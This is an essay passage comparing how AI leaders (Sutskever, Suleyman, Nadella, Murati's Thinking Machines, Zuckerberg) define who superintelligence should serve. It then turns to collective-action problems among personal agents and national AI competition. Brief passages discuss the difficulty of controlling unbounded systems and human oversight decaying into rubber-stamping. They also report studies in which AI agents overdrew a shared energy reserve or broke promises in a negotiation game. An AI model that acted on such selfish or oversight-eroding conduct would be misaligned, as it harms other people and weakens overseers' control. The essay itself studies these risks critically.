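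He thinks such an AI might be easier to build than one that cares only about people. He expects the AI to be sentient itself. People seem to understand others partly with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, and he thinks this is why human empathy extends to animals. An AI that understood other minds this way might care about sentient beings in general.

This is speculative, because nobody knows whether AI will be sentient or whether its empathy would work like ours. Human empathy is also a discouraging example, since most people feel some sympathy for pigs but still eat pork. Sutskever acknowledged that some people might think our empathy for animals isn't strong enough.

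Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs. If there were a trillion sentient AIs and eight billion people, people would make up less than 1% of the total. An AI that sincerely cared about all sentient beings equally could then give humanity's interests very little weight.

Sutskever conceded that his criterion, care for sentient life, might not be the best, but he wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He also thought capping the power of the strongest superintelligence would help, though he wasn't sure how to do it. He said people might not like what a very powerful system did if it pursued even a sensible goal too single-mindedly. He mentioned care for people and being "democratic" as other qualities the first superintelligence might have. Care for sentient life is therefore his leading suggestion rather than a settled commitment of the company.

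It is also unclear how the benefits would reach anyone. When Patel asked how the company would make money, Sutskever said the answer would "reveal itself". He expects rivals to copy any breakthrough, push prices down and specialise, so that one company's AI is best at litigation and another's at some other complicated work. Patel replied that the first company with such a learner could have copies of it learn every job. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said he had a strong intuition that things would go differently. If his intuition is wrong, even a safe superintelligence could leave most of the gains with its owners.

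### A superintelligence with limits

Mustafa Suleyman names humanity as the beneficiary and wants to keep it "at the top of the food chain". He uses the term "humanist superintelligence" for a series of systems that each work on a particular kind of problem, with limits on what they can do by themselves. He rules out an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) also rejects a system that could "endlessly improve and run away with itself".

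His reason is that nobody knows how to control such a system. Because it would keep getting smarter, people would have to keep containing and aligning it forever, and every company and government would have to succeed. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer, so he would rather build a system that is easier to control.

Medicine is Suleyman's main example. Microsoft tested a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on case challenges from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which list symptoms and ask for a diagnosis. Suleyman writes that the system solved 85% of them, while human doctors reach about 20% at most and order more expensive tests. These cases are very difficult, so the gap would probably be smaller for common complaints such as coughs and sore knees. A system like this could still do a lot of good without being able to write software or run a bank, but its range would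 be too narrow for it to be a superintelligence in the strict sense.

These limits can make AI systems less useful. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, and quoted Suleyman as saying that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". A medical system that has to wait for a doctor's approval will be slower at night than one that can act alone. A system limited to medicine may also fail to identify damp housing as the cause of a town's asthma. Suleyman accepts such losses in principle, but he doesn't specify in his essay how large a loss he would tolerate.

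His example of an AI companion fits the limits badly. He wants everyone who would like one to have a companion that helps them learn, get things done and feel supported. Its purpose is about as broad as that of Meta's personal agent, so Microsoft would have to keep it safe by restricting its autonomy rather than the subjects it covers. He does expect the companion to "push back in your best interests", whereas Zuckerberg is less clear about what an agent should do when a marathon runner wants a pizza.

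The most serious difficulty is that Microsoft's limits apply only to its own AI. If another company sells an unrestricted system that diagnoses faster and costs less, hospitals may buy that one. Suleyman himself warns that less safe systems might develop faster and "operate more freely". He answers that companies and governments will have to coordinate, and that being open about Microsoft's plans is a start. He is right that coordination is needed, but a published essay gives competitors little reason to slow down.

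Suleyman's goal is harder to pursue because Microsoft has put billions of dollars into OpenAI and Anthropic, so it stands to profit from much more general systems than the ones he wants to build. Microsoft had relied on OpenAI for its most advanced models, and their agreement put clear limits on what he could build when he arrived in 2024, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. A new agreement let him start his superintelligence team. At its Build conference in 2026, Microsoft presented a new generation of its own models and a partnership with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The partnership fits Suleyman's interest in medicine, but the clinic's patients already have the world-class care that he promised would be "available everywhere".

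### Nadella and the companies that pay twice

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive and Suleyman's boss, has a different beneficiary in mind, the company. His June essay, *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable* (Nadella, 2026), is about "the future of the firm". He argues that AI models can absorb what a company knows, which can then be sold to everyone else. He warns against a world in which every industry gives up its value to "a few models that eat everything they see", and compares this to the way outsourcing hollowed out industrial towns while national income kept rising. He thinks the public would not put up with such a world.

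His remedy is for each company to build two kinds of capital. Human capital is what its people know and can do, and "token capital" is the AI capability it builds and owns. A company would train AI on its own work, test it against its own goals and keep the results, so it could replace the underlying model without losing what the system had learned. An insurer, for example, could switch from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's and still have an AI that could identify the kinds of flood claim that tend to be fraudulent.

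In July, Satya Nadella argued that companies using outside models are "paying twice", once in fees and again in knowledge. Whenever an employee corrects a model, he wrote, the correction captures some of the company's know-how. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, points out that Microsoft sells the kind of private cloud system Nadella recommends. Ojha, in *Satya’s Convenient Truth*, concludes that the argument suits Microsoft's business and is probably right anyway.

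In *The Valley Is Terrified of AI* (2026), John Battelle, who writes about the technology business, thinks Nadella and Zuckerberg are both really arguing over who will "own the customer", now that OpenAI and Anthropic threaten to take customers from older companies. He would prefer to treat AI as a public good, like water or roads. Microsoft's stake in the argument explains why Nadella worries about a few models dominating but says little about a few cloud companies doing the same, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

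Nadella and Suleyman agree that people should stay in charge and that one giant system should not do everything. They agree less about who should benefit. If a private hospital chain trained an AI that was unusually good at spotting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, Nadella would advise the chain to keep that knowledge as a competitive advantage, while Suleyman would want every patient in the world to have it.

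Nadella's reasoning also applies inside a company. If a laboratory can learn enough from a customer's corrections to no longer need the customer, an employer could do the same with a nurse. He says human capital becomes more valuable as token capital grows, because people set the goals and notice what matters. That may be true of the people who set the goals, but most employees spend much of their day working toward goals that someone else set.

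### Models that people can retrain

Thinking Machines has a similar worry about a few models absorbing everyone's knowledge. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched the company in February 2025. In its founding statement, the company complained that knowledge of how to train advanced AI was concentrated in a few laboratories, and promised to make AI "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". It planned to publish papers and code so outsiders could learn how the systems work.

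Thinking Machines gives a fuller argument in a July 2026 essay, which borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that central planning fails because useful knowledge is scattered among people who can't easily write it down. A chef, for example, knows which regulars dislike coriander and when the fish is best, and that knowledge changes every week. Chess and mathematics are different because the goal is fixed and all the relevant information is available. The company concludes that AI can excel at chess on its own but has to work alongside the chef in the kitchen.

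A good objection to this is that copies of an AI, unlike Hayek's planners, could be in every kitchen at once and pool what they learned. Patel described nearly the same system to Sutskever, in which copies of a single model learn every job in the economy and combine their knowledge. If that works, knowledge may be scattered today only because people can't merge their minds.

Thinking Machines' partial answer is that the chef also decides what the restaurant is for. Even if an AI learned everything about the customers, somebody would still have to choose between a cheap neighbourhood place and a Michelin star. This is a better argument than the one about knowledge, but it shows that people ought to decide, and it would hold even if the AI ran restaurants better than people did.

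Thinking Machines wants customers to change the model's weights, which is a deeper kind of customisation than Meta's. Meta's Muse adapts to people mainly by remembering facts about them, while Meta controls the underlying model. Thinking Machines argues that instructions alone change a model's surface and leave its deeper habits in place. It also argues that if instructions could change a model deeply, attackers could easily manipulate it.

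Retraining a model takes skill and good data, so the people who benefit first will mostly be those in organisations. Tinker, Thinking Machines' tool for customising models, earns revenue from customers such as the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, which uses it for financial tasks, according to Fortune (2026). Thinking Machines writes about organisations "owning" their AI, but a clerk at Bridgewater may have little say over that AI. Meta's agent offers shallower customisation, but its users need only a phone.

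In July 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first model, with open weights. It handles audio and video as well as text. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company built Inkling from scratch and acknowledges that it isn't the strongest model available. Publishing the weights is a step towards the company's mission, since people can retrain Inkling without depending on the company. But Axios also reported that the final phase of training used data from other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In its essay that month, Thinking Machines warned that models inherit habits from the models that help to train them. Customers who want an AI with their own values may therefore first have to remove some of Kimi's habits.

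Open weights also make misuse harder to prevent. Thinking Machines admits that anyone who can change a model deeply can also change it for the worse, and says it is looking for ways to make models safer without taking ownership away from users. In its founding statement, the company expressed some confidence in monitoring AI systems after release. It can monitor customers who use Tinker on its computers, but it can't see what someone does with a downloaded copy of Inkling.

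### Who should run the hospitals?

In the health service example, the AI system can set budgets, book operations, order drugs and decide which new treatments are worth paying for. In trials, it has done all of this better than the officials.

Sutskever would presumably want to introduce the system gradually, perhaps in one region first, and let it learn from the staff. The mission would require it to be safe, but the company's website contains nothing about who should be able to overrule the system. Sutskever told Patel that if everyone had an AI to earn money and argue politics for them, each person might end up reading a little report and saying, "Great, keep it up." He called that "a precarious place to be in". A health minister who approved the system's monthly report would be in the same position. The only lasting solution Sutskever offered was for people to become partly AI through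 brain implants, and he said he didn't like it.

Care for sentient life would also change some of the system's decisions. Researchers test many new drugs on mice and monkeys. A system that cared only about patients would probably continue the tests whenever they helped, while one that cared about all sentient life might refuse to test a drug that would only slightly ease hay fever if the tests would kill many animals. Some people would welcome that, but a health service normally exists for its patients, and Sutskever doesn't explain how the AI should weigh patients' interests against those of animals.

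Suleyman would welcome the system as an adviser that could diagnose, predict and plan, but officials would make the important decisions. Keeping them in control might lead to more deaths. Suppose the system would prevent 3,000 deaths a year if it ran everything, but only 2,000 if officials could overrule it. Suleyman wants developers to avoid harm first and accelerate second, but that doesn't help much here, because the caution would itself result in 1,000 more deaths a year. The officials might still be right to insist on control if it let them stop a rare mistake that would kill far more people.

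Control can also become a formality. If the system makes 10,000 recommendations a day and 20 officials check them, each official has less than a minute per recommendation in an eight-hour day, and would approve nearly everything. Suleyman's essay doesn't specify how much people must understand to count as being in control.

Nadella would add that the health service should own whatever the system learns, so it could change suppliers without starting again. That is sensible advice for any public body, but it doesn't settle how much the officials should delegate.

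Thinking Machines would probably doubt that one system could do the whole job so well. A ward sister knows which surgeon needs longer for a hip replacement and which patient says he is fine when he isn't. The company would rather give each hospital an AI that its staff could retrain and correct as they worked. But it also says that machines should do whatever they can do reliably on their own, so it would have no reason to keep people booking appointments by hand.

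But in this case the single system has already done better in trials, which weakens the argument from local knowledge. The company could still use an argument it shares with Kulveit and colleagues, that institutions that don't need people stop caring about them. A health service that no longer depended on its nurses could more easily ignore their complaints about how it treated patients. That is a serious reason to keep people involved, though it would be hard to explain to the family of a patient who died because the waiting list was longer.

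Some decisions also have to follow the same rule everywhere. Suppose two hospitals each train an AI to do its best for their own patients, and both hospitals want the same donated liver. Thinking Machines hopes that different AIs will go on "disagreeing, competing, and learning from each other", but only one patient can have the liver. The country needs a common rule for who gets it, and the company's essay doesn't explain who should write that rule.

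## Serving each person, a nation or humanity as a whole

Conflicts arise whenever someone's AI agent affects people it does not serve. For example, two hospitals may each have a loyal AI system seeking the same donor liver, which only one of them can have. Such conflicts matter for most of the newer missions, whose developers promise something to each person and hope that humanity will gain as a result. Zuckerberg states this hope most openly. He expects that helping each person pursue their own goals will lead to a better future for everyone.

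Brandtzaeg (2026), a professor of media innovation in Oslo, agrees in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* that everyone should benefit from AI. But Brandtzaeg thinks Zuckerberg pictures society as billions of separate people and assumes that giving each of them a better assistant will lead to a good society.

### A hundred loyal agents

Suppose 100 people in a small town each have an agent that can hold tables at several restaurants on a Saturday, so that its owner can decide at the last minute. When an agent does this, its owner gains 3 points and each of the other 99 people loses 0.05 points because fewer tables are free.

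If one agent holds extra tables, its owner gains 3 points and hardly anyone notices. If all 100 do it, each person gains 3 points from their own agent but loses 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 because of the others, so everyone ends up 1.95 points worse off than if no agent had done it.

| Agents holding extra tables | Result for each of their owners | Result for each other person | Total for the town |
|---|---|---|---|
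| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3 | −0.05 | −1.95 |
| 61 | 0 | −3.05 | −118.95 |
| 100 | −1.95 | – | −195 |

Every agent in the town is aligned by Zuckerberg's definition, because it helps its owner get what the owner wants. No owner can fix the problem alone. If the other 99 agents are holding tables, an owner who tells hers to stop will lose 4.95 points instead of 1.95. She is 3 points better off if her agent holds tables, whatever the others do.

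The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this kind of problem the tragedy of the commons in 1968. In his example, herders share a pasture. Each herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so the herders keep adding cows until they ruin the grass.

Public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay, produce the opposite problem. If a street lamp costs 3 points and gives each of a town's 100 people 0.05, the town as a whole gets 5 points of benefit. But no loyal agent would advise its owner to spend 3 points to gain 0.05, so nobody buys the lamp.

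The result depends on the size of the side effects. If each person's held tables set everyone else back by only 0.02, each person would gain 3 and lose 1.98, and the town would be better off. Serving each person would then serve the whole group too, and even more so when the side effects are helpful, as when somebody invents a drug. Many of Zuckerberg's examples, such as baking with his daughter or learning a language, have small side effects. Agents that compete for jobs, flats or an official's attention could have much larger ones.

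### What happens when agents meet

Researchers have started looking for such problems in groups of AI agents. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) put four copies of the same model in a simulation and told each to keep its own electricity running. An agent could store energy, use less, add to a shared reserve or draw from it. The reserve refilled as long as the agents used it moderately. The paper describes agents drawing so much that they all had a worse supply later. A simple instruction to look after the reserve might have helped, but it would have had to come from someone thinking about the whole group.

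*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews other experiments of this kind. In one, researchers changed the order in which agents interacted and got substantially different group decisions from the same models and prompts. The review also notes that none of the experiments established that each agent was perfectly aligned to begin with. Some of the bad results may therefore come from faulty agents rather than loyal ones. The restaurant example doesn't have this problem because it is only arithmetic, but it doesn't show how common such cases will be.

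Jobs may be the most important case. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, modelled firms whose workers are also their customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the wages it saves, but the worker then has less to spend, so every firm in the market loses some sales.

In one of their illustrations, a firm replaces a worker earning $100 with AI that costs $30, saving $70. The worker spent half of her income on the industry's products and can replace only 30% of the income she has lost, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If the industry has ten firms, the one that laid her off loses only $3.50 of that, and the other nine lose $31.50 between them.

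Each further task is harder to automate, so the firms may stop before replacing everyone. But with these numbers, ten competing firms would automate 1.9 times as much as would maximize their combined profits. They would do this even if they all foresaw the result, and both workers and owners would lose. The problem would disappear if laid-off workers quickly found equally well-paid jobs, as Zuckerberg expects many people to do.

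Friendship and neighbourliness could suffer in a similar way. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a boiler gets a quick answer, but the neighbour he would have asked loses a little company and a reason to ask for help in return. Brandtzaeg worries that if most people do this, they will gradually stop forming the ties that hold a society together. He cites research linking heavy chatbot use to loneliness, though lonely people may be more likely to turn to chatbots. He accepts that an always-available agent can be a lifeline for an isolated person.

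### The case for letting each person choose

None of this shows that an AI serving "humanity" would do better. Someone, probably a company executive or a government official, would have to decide what humanity wants. Zuckerberg's point that people's values conflict has some formal support. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports that in models of alignment with many people, no single objective can satisfy everyone.

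Individual choice also limits the damage from mistakes. If one person's agent puts them on a bad diet, they suffer and their friends learn to avoid it. If a single AI chose everyone's diet, everyone would make the same mistake, and nobody would be on a different diet for comparison.

Individual choice also makes use of knowledge scattered among many people, a point Thinking Machines borrows from Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek gives the example of tin becoming scarce. Its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

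Hayek's argument shows that people can coordinate through prices without anyone being in charge, but not that they will take account of costs that have no price. Holding a table in the town is free, so the agents get no signal that it harms anyone. Hayek recognised this limit in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he wrote that society needs some substitute for prices when an owner's factory smoke or deforestation harms other people.

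The economist Kenneth Arrow found a different obstacle to serving humanity as a whole. Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe have to decide how to use a public supercomputer. Anna ranks vaccines first, then flood defences, then school tutoring. Ben ranks flood defences first, then tutoring, then vaccines. Chloe ranks tutoring first, then vaccines, then flood defences. The majority's preferences form a cycle, because vaccines beat flood defences, flood defences beat tutoring, and tutoring beats vaccines, each by two votes to one.

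Arrow proved in 1951 that majority voting is not the only method with this kind of trouble. When a group has at least two people and at least three options, no method of turning their individual rankings into one consistent group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every set of rankings that people might have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.
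- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

This is a good reason to distrust a company that says it has calculated what humanity wants. But Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings alone. A method that also measured how strongly people felt could avoid its result, although nobody can reliably compare the strength of Anna's feelings with Ben's. Arrow also did not prove that people have no common interests or that groups can't make reasonable decisions.

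The theorem is also little help to someone defending what happened in the town. All 100 people would rather that nobody held extra tables than that everybody did, so there is no disagreement to resolve. By choosing separately, they end up with the option they all like less.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) makes a more recent argument for personal AI. It argues that competing companies can serve people with different values better if they personalise their systems. It assumes that for every user, at least one company cares what that user does and shares at least one of the user's goals. The argument supports Zuckerberg's claim that people with opposing values can each have an AI that suits them. However, the paper defines a user's result as depending on the user's own action and the state of the world, which leaves out harm from other people's agents.

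### Bargains, taxes and table manners

Agents might close some of the gap by bargaining. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if negotiating cost nothing, people could settle such side effects among themselves. An agent that holds extra tables gains its owner 3 points but takes a total of 4.95 from the other 99 people. They could pay the owner 4 points to stop, and everyone would be better off. Nobody does this today because arranging 99 payments of about 0.04 points each would cost far more than it was worth. Agents could arrange them almost for free.

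*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) proposes a similar role for AI agents that represent writers and artists. They would negotiate licences with AI companies for works that are now too small to justify a lawyer's time. The paper also calls for oversight of these deals, because markets run by agents could fail in ways that other markets don't.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether AI agents can make deals and keep them. Two copies of a model cross a board of 16 squares, giving up a chip of the right colour for each square they enter. A player earns 20 points for reaching the far corner and 5 for each chip left over. One player starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so they often need each other's help.

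In one version, a player could promise the other chips for later moves and then break the promise. The researchers therefore let players negotiate contracts before moving, and software enforced them. Under one kind of contract, a player who couldn't hand over a promised chip immediately scored zero. Contracts helped the models cooperate more than ordinary trading did. The models had done badly on boards where only one player could finish alone, which is roughly the position of a landlord and a tenant who needs somewhere to live.

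Keeping an agreement is harder for a town than for two players with automatic enforcement. Among 100 people there are 4,950 pairs, and each person would like to break a promise while the other 99 keep it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find the same problem among firms. A voluntary agreement to automate less would collapse because each firm could make more money by ignoring it, so they recommend a tax on automation equal to the harm a firm does to its rivals. In the ten-firm example, the tax would be $31.50 per worker replaced.

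A tax would also work in the town. If an owner had to pay 4.95 points for holding extra tables, a loyal agent would advise against holding them, because the owner would gain only 3. The agents could keep serving their owners while the town avoided the loss. But somebody would have to estimate the harm and set the tax, and the owners may disagree about both.

Courts are better suited to large harms from a single agent than to thousands of tiny harms, since nobody will sue over 0.05 points. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that even when the harm is large, people can't hold anyone liable unless they can trace it to the agent that caused it. That requires a record of what each agent decided and did. Agents also work quickly, so one with a faulty instruction might place forty orders before anyone looked.

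Sometimes a simple shared rule is enough. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had looked after pastures, forests and fisheries for centuries without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The restaurants could similarly allow one booking per person per evening.

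The companies that run agents could write some of these rules. In an example from *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), agents betting on future events in a prediction market copy the early bets and ignore unusual opinions. The operator could delay showing the totals so that agents have to think for themselves. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) recommends designing such safeguards deliberately, because selfish agents that do no harm in a closed test could commit fraud once they can reach the wider economy.

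Agents would also have to adapt when the rules changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to suggest that highly personalised assistants may slow this adaptation, because they remember what their users used to value. If the town came to see holding extra tables as rude, an agent that had learned its owner's old habits might keep doing it.

In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg accepts that people in an ideal liberal democracy agree to restrict some freedoms "to protect the common good". He thinks users of personal superintelligence should face restrictions only when these are "truly required". He mostly discusses restrictions in connection with crime and national security, but the restaurant example suggests that ordinary uses could require some too.

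### Who falls outside "everyone"?

Bargaining helps only people who have an agent to bargain for them. If 99 people in the town have agents that hold tables, the one person without an agent loses 4.95 points, more than anyone else. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. Muse had reached only adults in the United States and Canada by October 2026. Meta can expand to other countries, but people not yet included in "everyone" may feel the effects of these agents long before they can use one.

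The writer Claudia Aranda's open reply to Zuckerberg, *Top ve Ayna* ("The Ball and the Mirror"), centres on who belongs to the humanity he says he serves (Aranda, 2026). Yeni Özgür Politika published it in Turkish translation on 25 August. Aranda thinks he leaves out billions of people who have no connection, no device or no place in the way of life his products assume. She writes that he addresses the public when he promises tutors and free tools, but governments, competitors and investors when he turns to export controls.

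She agrees with him that nobody should trust a single company with a monopoly on dangerous AI. Her main objection is that he confuses sharing the use of a technology with sharing power over it. People with agents would still depend on whoever trained the models, owned the computers and set the terms. And if each person is busy improving their own life through a private agent, she thinks they would each accept the terms of service as a user instead of bargaining together, as a public, over the conditions they share.

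Aranda also applies a test from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society arranges its inequalities to benefit the people who are worst off. Suppose one plan for AI gives nine people 10 points each and a tenth person nothing, while another gives all ten people 6. The first has the higher average, 9 against 6, but Rawls would choose the second. Aranda accuses Zuckerberg of judging the future by the average. This is slightly unfair, because offering a free version to billions of people also promises something to the poor, although anyone who can't get online gets nothing from it.

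People who are online can still get an AI that suits them badly. In Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone*, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt note that Southeast Asia has many languages and cultures that AI developers elsewhere may not know well. They point to SEA-LION, a Singaporean model built around the region's languages, as a better approach. The problem extends beyond Southeast Asia. According to Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure*, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank said that high-income countries hold more than 80% of the world's datasets and that less than 2% of the data represents sub-Saharan Africa.

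Sagun Trajano and Luyt also recall that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised Facebook access in developing countries as a way to give everyone information, but they argue that the company gained most. UN investigators later documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. Sagun Trajano and Luyt don't blame subsidised access for that, but they conclude that expanding quickly without good moderation can let harm grow.

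Personal AI agents can affect people who are not yet born. If farmers' agents help them drain an aquifer over forty years, everyone using an agent today may gain, but people born in 2080 will have dry wells. Many farmers care about their grandchildren and could tell their agents so. But the grandchildren would depend on that goodwill, because they cannot instruct an agent or bid for computing power before they are born.

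Animals also depend on people's goodwill. An AI agent that finds its owner the cheapest eggs gives a hen's suffering only as much weight as the owner does. A promise to serve "humanity" can be read generously to include future people, but it still leaves out animals. Ilya Sutskever's idea of an AI that cares about all sentient life would count animals' interests directly.

### Everyone, with America in front

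TechRadar's *I read Mark Zuckerberg's 'The Future is for Everyone' AI manifesto* calls it a "glaring contradiction" to put superintelligence in everyone's hands while having the United States and its allies determine how people can use it. Zuckerberg expects the leading countries to shape how far democracy spreads, so he wants the leading systems to "encode our values, grow our economy, and advance national security". He thinks falling behind would almost certainly be a bigger and longer-lasting threat to national security than any particular danger from AI.

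He therefore wants America to build power stations and data centres faster, avoid rules that delay new models, and keep restricting sales of advanced chips to rival countries. He writes that countries like China bring more than a gigawatt of nuclear power online every other week. That figure must be far too high, since China's entire nuclear fleet came to only about 60 gigawatts in 2025, but China does build infrastructure very quickly.

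Zuckerberg favours openness more for software than for chips. He opposes restricting Americans' access to foreign open models, because that would leave people with worse AI and centralise control. He wants American developers to compete by making better open models, and he defends their right to train models on the output of other models.

The phrase "our values" is hard to reconcile with aligning each agent with its own user. He could reply that he means freedom and individual choice, which let people pursue whatever else they like. Those values leave room for a good deal of disagreement, but an agent built around individual choice is not neutral for people who want their family or religious community to make important decisions with them.

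Export controls may also prevent a developer in a restricted country from buying enough chips to build her own superintelligence, but Zuckerberg hopes she will use an American one. She might benefit a great deal from it while having little say in how it works, which resembles the dole he warned about in 2025.

Meta's spending is also partly national. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* reports that Meta will set up a $1 billion "Future is for Everyone Fund" for American communities where it owns and operates data centres. The fund is narrower than its name suggests, though residents of those communities have a good claim to the money because they live beside the data centres.

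### Meta and xAI work for the military

Meta's licence for Llama once ruled out military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and contractors working with them, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It later extended the exception to several allied countries. In May 2025 it announced that it would develop headsets for American soldiers with Anduril, a weapons company, using technology that Meta had developed for consumers.

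In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. xAI launched a set of products called Grok for Government less than a week after Grok had praised Hitler on X. That September the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, arranged for agencies to use Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the military would add Grok to the AI models on its networks.

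Since the merger, xAI has also belonged to SpaceX, one of the military's most important suppliers. SpaceX launches American spy satellites and sells Starshield, a government version of its satellite network.

Much government work fits these companies' missions. An agency that uses Grok to answer questions about pensions may save people hours on the telephone. Military work changes who benefits from the AI and who directs it, as it does for Mistral. A soldier may be safer with a headset that shows him where his fellow soldiers are, but his commanders decide what the system is for, and he can't direct it toward his personal goals.

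### Can one country's lead protect everyone?

The argument for American leadership is that some country will probably build superintelligence first, and that an elected government with free courts and newspapers is more likely to use it well than a dictatorship. A dictatorship with a large lead could watch its own people constantly and threaten its neighbours, while a democracy could defend countries that have no advanced AI and share its medicines with them. Zuckerberg adds that if American developers get more than a few months ahead, they may be able to spend more time on safety.

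Most people in most countries would have good reason to prefer a superintelligence controlled by a democracy to one controlled by a dictator, if those were the only choices. But an elected government answers to its own voters. A woman in Manila can't vote in American elections and has no guarantee that the next president will protect the Philippines or share anything with it.

A lead makes people safer only if the leader uses the extra time to be careful. If short leads matter as much as Zuckerberg thinks, the leader would rarely have a good moment to slow down. Chinese officials can reason the same way about their own country. Each side then hurries because the other might, and both have less time to test their systems.

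Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country that tried to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

Whom a national lead in AI protects will often depend on details such as what the government does with early access to new models. Zuckerberg proposes giving the US government such access, and suggests it could also have some period of advantage in using the most advanced systems. If officials use the models to find software flaws and report them to the companies responsible, a hospital in Manila can install the same repairs as a hospital in Ohio that runs the same software. But governments sometimes keep flaws secret to spy on other countries, and the United States has a formal process for deciding when to do so. Both hospitals would then remain exposed to anyone else who found the flaw.
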